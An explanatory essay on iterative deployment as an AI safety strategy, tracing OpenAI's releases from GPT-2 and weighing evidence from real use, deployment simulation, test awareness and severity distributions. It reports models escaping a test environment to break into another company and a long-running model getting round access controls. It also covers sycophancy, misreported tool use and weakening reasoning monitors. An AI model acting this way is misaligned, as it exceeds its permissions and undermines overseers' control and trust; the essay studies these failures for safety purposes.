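# Iterative deployment of AI systems as a bet on learning from bounded failures

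## What iterative deployment is and how developers came to it

Iterative deployment is a strategy in which an AI company releases increasingly capable versions of its systems and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued for it most explicitly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described gradual release as "the best way to make an AI system safe" in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog. OpenAI tests its models before release, but says an essential part of the safety work can only begin once people outside the company are using them. A drug maker, by contrast, has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, though it also watches for side effects afterwards.

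OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, gives three aims for iterative deployment. The first is to learn from real use, which exposes risks and kinds of misuse that testers did not think of. The second is to help people and institutions adapt by letting them get to know weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The third is to give people the benefits of AI.

These aims do not all call for the same kind of release. A developer may learn a good deal about misuse from a small group of selected users, but society can hardly adapt to a system the public has not encountered. Spreading the benefits is not a safety aim. It is a reason to release a system whether or not anyone learns from it, and it coincides with the company's interest in earning income.

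Staged release, a narrower idea, means widening access to one system in steps, for example from staff to selected users to the public. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model before, or without, any public release.

How well the strategy works depends on how severe the failures are. A bounded failure does limited enough harm that people can recover, find the cause and correct it, though it can still ruin a company or kill people. After a decisive failure, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, people can no longer correct course. OpenAI acknowledges that failures could range from harm to one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The severity distribution describes how likely failures of each size are, from trivial to decisive.

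A warning shot is a bounded failure that shows a danger which could later be decisive. A recent candidate came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, as Fortune reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026). Such failures raise the question of misalignment, which occurs when an AI's actions depart from what its developers or users intend. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane points out that an AI can be misaligned without being conscious or malicious. OpenAI lists misalignment beside two other sources of harm, misuse by people and disruption of society.

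A developer that releases AI systems step by step is betting that bounded failures will come first and that it will learn enough from them to prevent the decisive one.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could write several coherent paragraphs on a given theme. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not publish the model because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller model instead and called the decision an experiment, adding that it was not sure the decision was right.

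In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full GPT-2 model with a staged release. It released a version with 345 million parameters to everyone and shared two larger ones, including the full model, with partners who worked on AI and security. The staff wrote that releasing in stages would let people assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next. In choosing what to release, they weighed how easily users could get coherent text out of each size, how soon other laboratories would build the same thing, and what evidence they had of actual use. By August OpenAI had released a version about twice as large. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it planned to publish the full model a few months later but said it might reconsider if a partner found something worrying or somebody used the current version maliciously. Neither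 stopped the release. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, OpenAI released four sizes over nine months.

Those nine months gave OpenAI time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to the presence of large language models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford. Two of the later aims, learning and adaptation, were thus already present in 2019.

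GPT-2 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters. A developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have copied, so each stage of the release was irreversible. With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI instead kept the model on its own computers and let approved customers send text to it through an interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. First, selling access would pay for research. Second, smaller firms could use a model too large for them to run. Third, since nobody could predict all the model's uses, it was safer to start with narrow access and widen it over time than to publish a model whose "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turned up. The company reviewed each application before it went live and cut off customers who caused harm.

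Learning from release became practical when developers began hosting their models, because they could watch what people did with them and respond. A developer keeps this control only while the model's parameters stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

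After nearly two years of this, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first author, Miles Brundage, led its policy research. The company had prepared above all for influence operations, in which people would use GPT-3 to write political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing the model, but many of them wanted something else, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the text GPT-3 would produce, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

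This is a fair example of the strategy working, because OpenAI learned from modest harms that its understanding of misuse was wrong in several respects. But the account comes from OpenAI itself, which had the most interest in the result. The company was then still only exploring ways to share statistics on such incidents, so outsiders could not check how much misuse it had caught or missed.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended iterative deployment from a way of running a product to a position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the company means AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that theory often misleads in practice, so developers should deploy less powerful versions and learn from them in order to have as few "one shot to get it right" situations as possible. A gradual transition would also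 let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". In April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that the company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before its release, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it would release new systems to a steadily broadening group of people.

### Continuous and discontinuous worlds

OpenAI's March 2025 post gave the practice a theory by describing two ways AGI might arrive. In a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until one appears that changes everything. Earlier systems don't closely resemble it, so developers can learn little from them except the habit of being careful. People who believe this will treat today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as a rehearsal. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of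 increasingly useful systems. The next system is much like the present one, so lessons carry over, and a company that keeps its model in the laboratory misses knowledge it will need. OpenAI therefore concluded that in this world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI wrote that it had once held the first view and now held the second. It also observed that people who expected a jump saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who did not saw it as an opportunity to learn.

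The continuous picture has some merit as a description of the years up to 2025. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI noted that language models had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough that people take it for a human. People had spoken of this as a great threshold for decades, but OpenAI wrote that when it came, "daily life just kept going".

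But steady growth in usefulness is not enough to support the conclusion. Capability can grow in small steps while the worst harm a failure could do grows in a large one, just as water in a reservoir rises smoothly until it goes over the dam. The many days without a flood are poor evidence about the day it happens. Lessons from earlier models may also stop applying to later ones. OpenAI concedes in the same post that such insights are "useful but not definitive". It had already noted in its 2023 plan that continuity could end if an AGI able to speed up its own development brought major changes "surprisingly quickly".

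Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He said some of OpenAI's systems might differ a great deal from their predecessors, and he did not find the company's assurance on this point convincing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, objected to the method itself, saying that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has dealt with it.

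### The dispute over GPT-2

The March 2025 post used GPT-2 as its example of discontinuous thinking. Brundage, who had by then left the company, replied sharply. He had signed the original announcement and had been closely involved in the discussions about release. Nolan reported that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed the approach, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage also said that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would come in one leap.

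The documents support Brundage's account of the history. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the delay by the risk that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, spam and similar abuses, and did not present it as a rehearsal for AGI. The May 2019 schedule, which included a pause for evidence after every stage, is hard to distinguish from what OpenAI later recommended. Altman has since moved somewhat closer to this account. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he called the nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

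The two sides in the dispute over whether the worry was misplaced are partly talking about different things. Many researchers said in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The worst fears did not come true after the full release. Brundage accepts that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but he denies that this makes it the responsible choice for people who did not yet know the outcome.

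Jack Clark, another author of the 2019 announcement, later co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Looking back in 2024, he wrote that it is hard to predict when an imagined risk will arrive, at what scale, and how severe its effects will be (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). He meant this as a caution against basing policy on imagined risks, but it applies equally to a forecast that the next system will do little harm.

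Brundage worried most about the decision rule he saw behind the new account of GPT-2. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify holding back, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His objection challenges the basis of iterative deployment, because learning from failures means waiting for evidence. That is often reasonable for bounded failures, since the evidence arrives in time to be useful. But overwhelming evidence of a decisive failure might not arrive until the disaster itself does.

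### The limits OpenAI sets to its own strategy

OpenAI has never proposed to release everything to everyone. In its February 2023 plan, it acknowledged that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, for example if deployment began to empower malicious actors or speed up an unsafe race, and said it would then change its approach significantly. In its March 2025 post, it listed other options for models whose risks outweigh their benefits: testing them in secure settings, restricting them to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

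In December 2025, in OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard. In April 2026, in *Our principles*, he presented it as part of resilience, society's capacity to withstand what AI brings. He argued that society has to contend with each level of capability in turn, and that this takes time. He added that OpenAI did "not mean this as our only safety strategy". He said the company also had to build safe systems and do technical work on alignment, and that it might at times have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers before going further.

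Events in the following months gave those reservations more weight. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI had also begun requiring models to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company, a stage that a strategy centred on public release had largely left out.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Ana Maria Constantin's summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each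 threshold. The two men also wrote that OpenAI had suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from its training environment.

As written, the proposal reverses the burden of proof that Brundage had complained about. A developer would need evidence of safety to proceed, whereas Brundage thought critics had previously needed evidence of danger to stop one. The proposal still moves in steps and relies on learning between them. It is unclear how much it would constrain anyone. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) interpreted limits that keep evolving as a fancy way of having none.

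### How far other developers agree

Altman's phrase "industry standard" is right in the sense that the leading companies all sell a succession of improving models and study how people use them, but they do not all regard release as a safety measure in itself. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic agreed that safety research has to be empirical and needs access to the most capable models. Yet in 2022 it had kept the first version of its model Claude from the public and used it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the race. On this view, a developer can learn a good deal from a model without releasing it. Google DeepMind also works empirically, and its 2025 paper on the safety of AGI bases this approach on an explicit assumption that capabilities will grow without large jumps.

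By the end of 2026, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI had narrowed, and both companies were talking about ways to slow AI development. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, another author of the GPT-2 announcement, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Frank Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. This waiting period protects against failures that happen inside a company before the public can discover them.

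### What has to be true for the bet to pay

The case for iterative deployment depends on several conditions all holding. A developer that detects every fault gains little if the first serious one is too damaging to recover from, and a long run of mild failures does not help a company that ignores them.

1. Use has to reveal the failures. A fault that stays hidden in ordinary use, or that appears only in models more capable than those already released, gives nobody anything to learn from.
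2. Failures have to come in survivable sizes, and the survivable ones have to come first. It is not enough for decisive failures to be rare if one of them can arrive without smaller failures of the same kind before it.
3. The steps from one system to the next have to be small enough for the lessons to carry over. This concerns the ways in which systems fail as much as their scores on tests of ability.
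4. Failures have to stay contained while people work out what happened. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts. It can do neither with one that thousands of people have downloaded, or that has itself got out of the developer's control.
5. Developers and governments have to act on what they see. They need to understand the cause well enough to remove it, and to accept a delay when they cannot, even if a competitor does not wait.
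6. Society has to have time to adjust before the next release. Steps that look small to an engineer can still follow one another faster than a legislature can pass a law or a hospital can secure its computers.

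## How use reveals failures, and which failures it misses

In iterative deployment, a developer gives a new model to a limited group and monitors what the model does. When it detects a failure, the developer pauses access and looks for the cause. It then builds new tests from the failure, retrains the model or adds safeguards, lets more people use the model, and repeats the cycle.

### What each step needs

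The limited group of early users has to use the model much as later users will. A software company's staff are good early users of a coding agent, but they don't represent people who will ask a chatbot whether to leave their husbands. The group also has to be large enough for the failure to occur, and the developer must be able to cut off access. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through a private trial, limited how much text customers could generate, and tested some new uses with a few customers first.

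Monitoring requires records of the model's actions and the right to read them. To detect a failure, staff also need to know what counts as one. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse of GPT-3 because it had no clear policy covering it.

When use reveals a serious failure, somebody needs the authority to pause the release, usually on incomplete evidence and against the wishes of people who want the model available. Finding the cause is harder than in ordinary software, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced the behaviour. A new test has to cover more than the incident that prompted it, or the developer will learn only whether the model makes the same mistake again. Retraining has to remove the fault without introducing another. Before widening access, the developer also needs evidence that the fix works in real use as well as on the new test,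 which usually means another limited release.

### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI went through the whole cycle in 2026 with a model it never released, and described the process that July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The model could work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored it.

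The monitoring turned up behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got round controls on what it could reach, in one case saying openly that it was doing so. OpenAI had designed its tests for shorter tasks. Its safety controls also dealt with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. A model that works for hours or days can take steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved.

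One incident had effects outside OpenAI, although nobody outside the company had access to the model. Staff had told the model to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to submit them to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and published a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the technique and used it in record-setting entries. The episode was harmless and even useful, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

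OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests to provoke similar behaviour. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that a model trained to retain them stayed aligned for longer. It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a session. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

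The finding about memory is the most valuable part of this diagnosis because it identifies a cause that training can address. But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because a model has not lost track of a control if its output describes getting around it.

To check the new monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, though OpenAI gave no figures, and it judged all the misses to be of low severity. The replay was also inexact, because the model does not act the same way every time and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation perfectly. One of the misses rated low-severity was a command to shut down every process that the model had permission to stop in one computing environment. The command timed out before it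 took effect. The damage would probably have stayed within that environment, but rating an action by its actual outcome can understate the harm it could have done.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. When it published its July post several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was adjusting them to interrupt people less often.

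This was a success for iterative deployment. The failures were small, the staff noticed them, and OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards before giving more people access. The episode is weaker evidence that the underlying tendency is gone, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted them, and several weeks is a short time to look for new kinds. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of this. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, was a step towards regular disclosure. It set out how the company would track, investigate and publish such cases, and came with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

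The case also shows why the cycle has to start before public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) notes that outside testers have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its launch. Testing at that stage could not have caught failures that arose earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face incident. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work within AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but that does not undermine its point about timing.

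### What GPT-3's misuse taught OpenAI about its tests

OpenAI had learned a similar lesson from GPT-3, whose customers misused it in ways the company had not prepared for. Standard academic tests were little help in measuring this misuse. Some covered only a narrow harm, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers used GPT-3 to write text. The tests also tended to leave out erotic content, which OpenAI had found was associated with misuse. The company therefore developed its own measures of toxicity and its own classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and prohibited kinds. It then used these to filter the training data for later models. It had been less strict with GPT-3's training data because it had first seen the model as a research project, not a product.

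So misuse of one model led OpenAI to change how it trained the next, which is the aim of iterative deployment. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it had found, so the number of customers it blocked can't show what it missed. It ended its 2022 account by asking what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though some of its testers had sensed a problem beforehand.

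According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, yet none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

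OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could tell from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported at the time that 500 million people used the product each week, so a fault could reach a great many of them in four or five days.

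OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

This also helps explain why the small trial gave no warning. People tend to enjoy sycophancy, at least at first, and OpenAI was judging the update partly by whether users liked it. A trial with ten times as many people would have measured their approval more precisely but would not have exposed the problem, because staged release does little to catch faults that score well on the developer's metrics.

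OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence rested on judgement and the user trials looked good. It planned to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time, and to let volunteers try some future versions before launch.

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. This was important to know, but OpenAI could have learned it without releasing a worse version, by studying how people used the one they already had.

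### How much a developer can learn without exposing anyone

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The company samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes a reply to that real message, but no user sees it.

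Another AI model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or producing prohibited sexual content. An automated audit also looks for kinds nobody has recorded before. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. It can then apply the same graders to real conversations with the released model to see how accurate the forecast was.

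OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations held with four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a kind of misbehavior really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. An audit of the simulated replies would also have revealed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 was released. In this new fault, the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during this period.

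The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is more reserved. It compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. For changes that large, it also correctly predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests.

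The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce. They registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results. A developer would therefore not have had quite the same forecasts on the day of release.

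A more basic limit of simulation is that it tends to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, and a developer would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages. In real use, if 500 million people each held one conversation a week, the one-in-10-million failure would occur about 50 times a week. Release can thus reveal failures that a simulation will very likely miss, but it does so by letting them happen to people. That may be acceptable when the failure is a wrong answer about tax, but it is a poor way to discover failures that must never happen.

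Old conversations also provide little evidence about new uses. When a model can do something its predecessors could not, people will ask it for things no earlier user requested. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a jump in what models can do. The new model wrote only one reply in each conversation in the main study, so the study would have missed harm that builds up over weeks of talking.

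Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. Giving an untested agent access to the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead used a second AI model to simulate the agent's tools, drawing on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. A third model then tried to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. With the best set-up, it picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

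People outside the company can do this less accurately with public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 using OpenAI's recent data. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to spot large problems, but they are hardly precise enough to check a company's exact figures.

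A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a new model from conversations with the old one, without exposing anyone to the new model. Deployment Simulation lets developers use each release to learn more about the next, and it might well have caught GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had given it a grader for sycophancy. It still requires a first release to supply the conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes it as one tool among several, together with fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, and audits that try to provoke failures.

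### Faults that training hides

The cycle depends on somebody noticing a problem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a very common way of training AI models, makes problems harder to notice. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Wentworth compares this to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers fix some of the errors, but they also learn to write programs that fail without a message, which makes the dashboard look just as good.

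If raters consistently overlook some kind of fault, training will not remove it and may favour answers that contain it, even if nobody intends this. The developer then sees fewer and fewer failures and takes this for progress. But a clean record could come from a safe model or from one whose remaining faults are invisible to the people checking it.

One critic replied that Wentworth treated the question as all or nothing. The critic argued that training on feedback partly fixes problems and partly hides them, and that the outcome depends on whether it fixes enough. On this view, some possible worlds are safe only because researchers improved such methods in advance, or found particular failures early and developed better methods in response.

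Wentworth answered that companies will train away obvious faults anyway, because customers complain about them. Extra safety work of the same kind would matter only if ordinary product improvement fell just short of what was needed, which he thinks is very unlikely. The two therefore disagree mainly about how common such cases are. Wentworth also thinks learning by trial and error will almost certainly fail for AGI. His analogies explain how it could fail, but they do not justify a probability anywhere near that high.

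The sycophantic update fits his argument up to a point. OpenAI rewarded what users liked, and the model acquired a fault that did not show up in users' ratings. But staff noticed the problem within days because they were also reading what people said about the model. A milder form of sycophancy, without the absurd flattery, might have lasted much longer.

Developers can partly check for this kind of hiding by keeping some examples of a failure out of training and seeing whether the model improves on those too. If it behaves better only in the situations it was trained on, the cause is probably still there. This check only works for failures the developer already knows about.

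### Models that suspect a test

A model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that models have become better at recognising tests as they have grown more capable, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is a marked case. If suspecting a test were enough to make a model behave well, a developer could complete every step of the cycle, write new tests after each failure, and still not know how the model would behave when it thought nobody was checking.

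But recognising a test is different from acting on that knowledge, and there is little evidence about the latter. In the safety report on Mythos 5.2 that cheema examined, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount its results.

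In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six of the company's models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test improved its behavior when the stated purpose was right and worsened it when the purpose was wrong. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

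It is reassuring that those six models actually behaved better in that kind of task than the tests had suggested. But test results can be wrong in either direction, so a developer cannot simply assume they are too favourable and add a safety margin.

Models are less likely to recognise tests that resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled. It recognised nearly all of the traditional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be checking its work in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations.

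Iterative deployment has an advantage here because developers can learn from real use when their tests are misleading. Hsu and Arnesen could find the gap only because the models were already deployed. But this kind of comparison can't identify a model that behaves well in both tests and everyday use and would act differently only when it had much more to gain. Critics have this possibility in mind when they refer to the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could cause a decisive failure if it were misaligned.

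Developers also look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Deployment Simulation relies on this reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes having one AI read another's reasoning and actions as a core approach to preventing harm. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that its tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If a model stops writing down what it intends, a developer may see the same behaviour but understand it much less.

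### Harms without an incident

Each case so far involved a specific event that somebody could investigate, but some harms involve no such event. In its account of GPT-3, OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit the person who uses it but lower the overall quality of information. Every customer may be satisfied and every text may comply with the rules, so a monitor that examines conversations one by one will miss the harm, which comes from the combined effect of many texts. OpenAI said at the time that it lacked a good understanding of its models' net effect on jobs, and that its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

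Leaded petrol is an older example, which Wentworth also uses. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have shown what decades of exhaust fumes would do to people. People learned the effects only after everyone had been exposed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could take control away from people in this way without any sudden seizure of power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these functions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may be sensible and popular at the time. A firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, and a state that depends on AI companies for revenue may be reluctant to restrain them. The paper argues that people's loss of influence could become permanent.

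In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI with an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance and economic disruption. These harms weaken a society's ability to recover and can reinforce one another, until a shock that the society would once have survived causes it to collapse. Each earlier harm would count as a bounded failure on its own, and a developer could respond properly to every one of them and still contribute to a decisive failure.

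Both arguments describe how such a decline might work, but neither shows that one has begun. An obvious objection is that slow harms leave time to respond. People eventually connected lead with its effects, and governments banned it from petrol. Statistics on employment, trust or loneliness can show a trend that no single conversation would. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that time helps only while people keep enough power to use it, and they expect that power to erode. Governments could ban leaded petrol because they did not depend on it for their own decisions.

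Even if people keep that power, learning from each release before the next works poorly for harms that appear slowly. The four ChatGPT models that Williams and colleagues studied came out within about eight months. At that rate, a developer would release about 30 models in the time it took a five-year harm to appear, and it would be hard to say which of them the developer should have held back.

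## What distribution of severity the strategy requires

The severity distribution determines whether small failures come before a decisive one, and often enough for people to learn from them. Nobody has measured that distribution for AI, so any calculation has to use illustrative numbers, but it still shows which shapes of distribution would make the strategy work or fail.

### How many warnings a power law gives

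Suppose that developers and governments learn something from any failure that kills at least m = 100 people, and that a decisive failure kills all D = 8 billion people alive. Suppose also that severity follows a power law, as the sizes of earthquakes, wars and power cuts roughly do. Then, among failures that kill at least m people, the share that kill more than x is (m/x)ᵃ for some positive constant a.

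The exponent a determines how quickly failures become rarer as they get bigger. If a is 1, failures at least ten times as large are a tenth as common. If a is 0.5, they are about a third as common, and if a is 0.1, they are still about 80% as common. Power laws are heavy-tailed, meaning very large events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve, and a smaller exponent makes the tail heavier.

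Substituting D for x gives the share of these failures that are decisive, (m/D)ᵃ. If that share is one in 38, the first decisive failure will on average be the 38th, after 37 warnings. The expected number of warnings is therefore (D/m)ᵃ − 1.

| Exponent a | Share of failures that are decisive | Expected warnings before the first decisive failure | Warnings among these that kill over a million people |
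|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 80 million | about 80 million | about 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 8,900 | about 8,900 | about 88 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 38 | about 37 | about 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 6 | about 5 | 1 or 2 |

With an exponent of 0.5 or more, people would have ample warning. They would live through dozens of disasters that each killed over a million people before the decisive one, and it is hard to believe that they would keep releasing AI systems in the same way. This is the most favourable case for the developers' bet. Because a power law includes disasters of every intermediate size, even a very heavy tail usually produces a terrible but survivable one first.

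The decisive failure can come much earlier than average. With an exponent of 0.1, there is a 16% chance that the first failure above 100 deaths is the decisive one. With an exponent of 0.2, there is about a one in eight chance that the decisive failure is among the first five.

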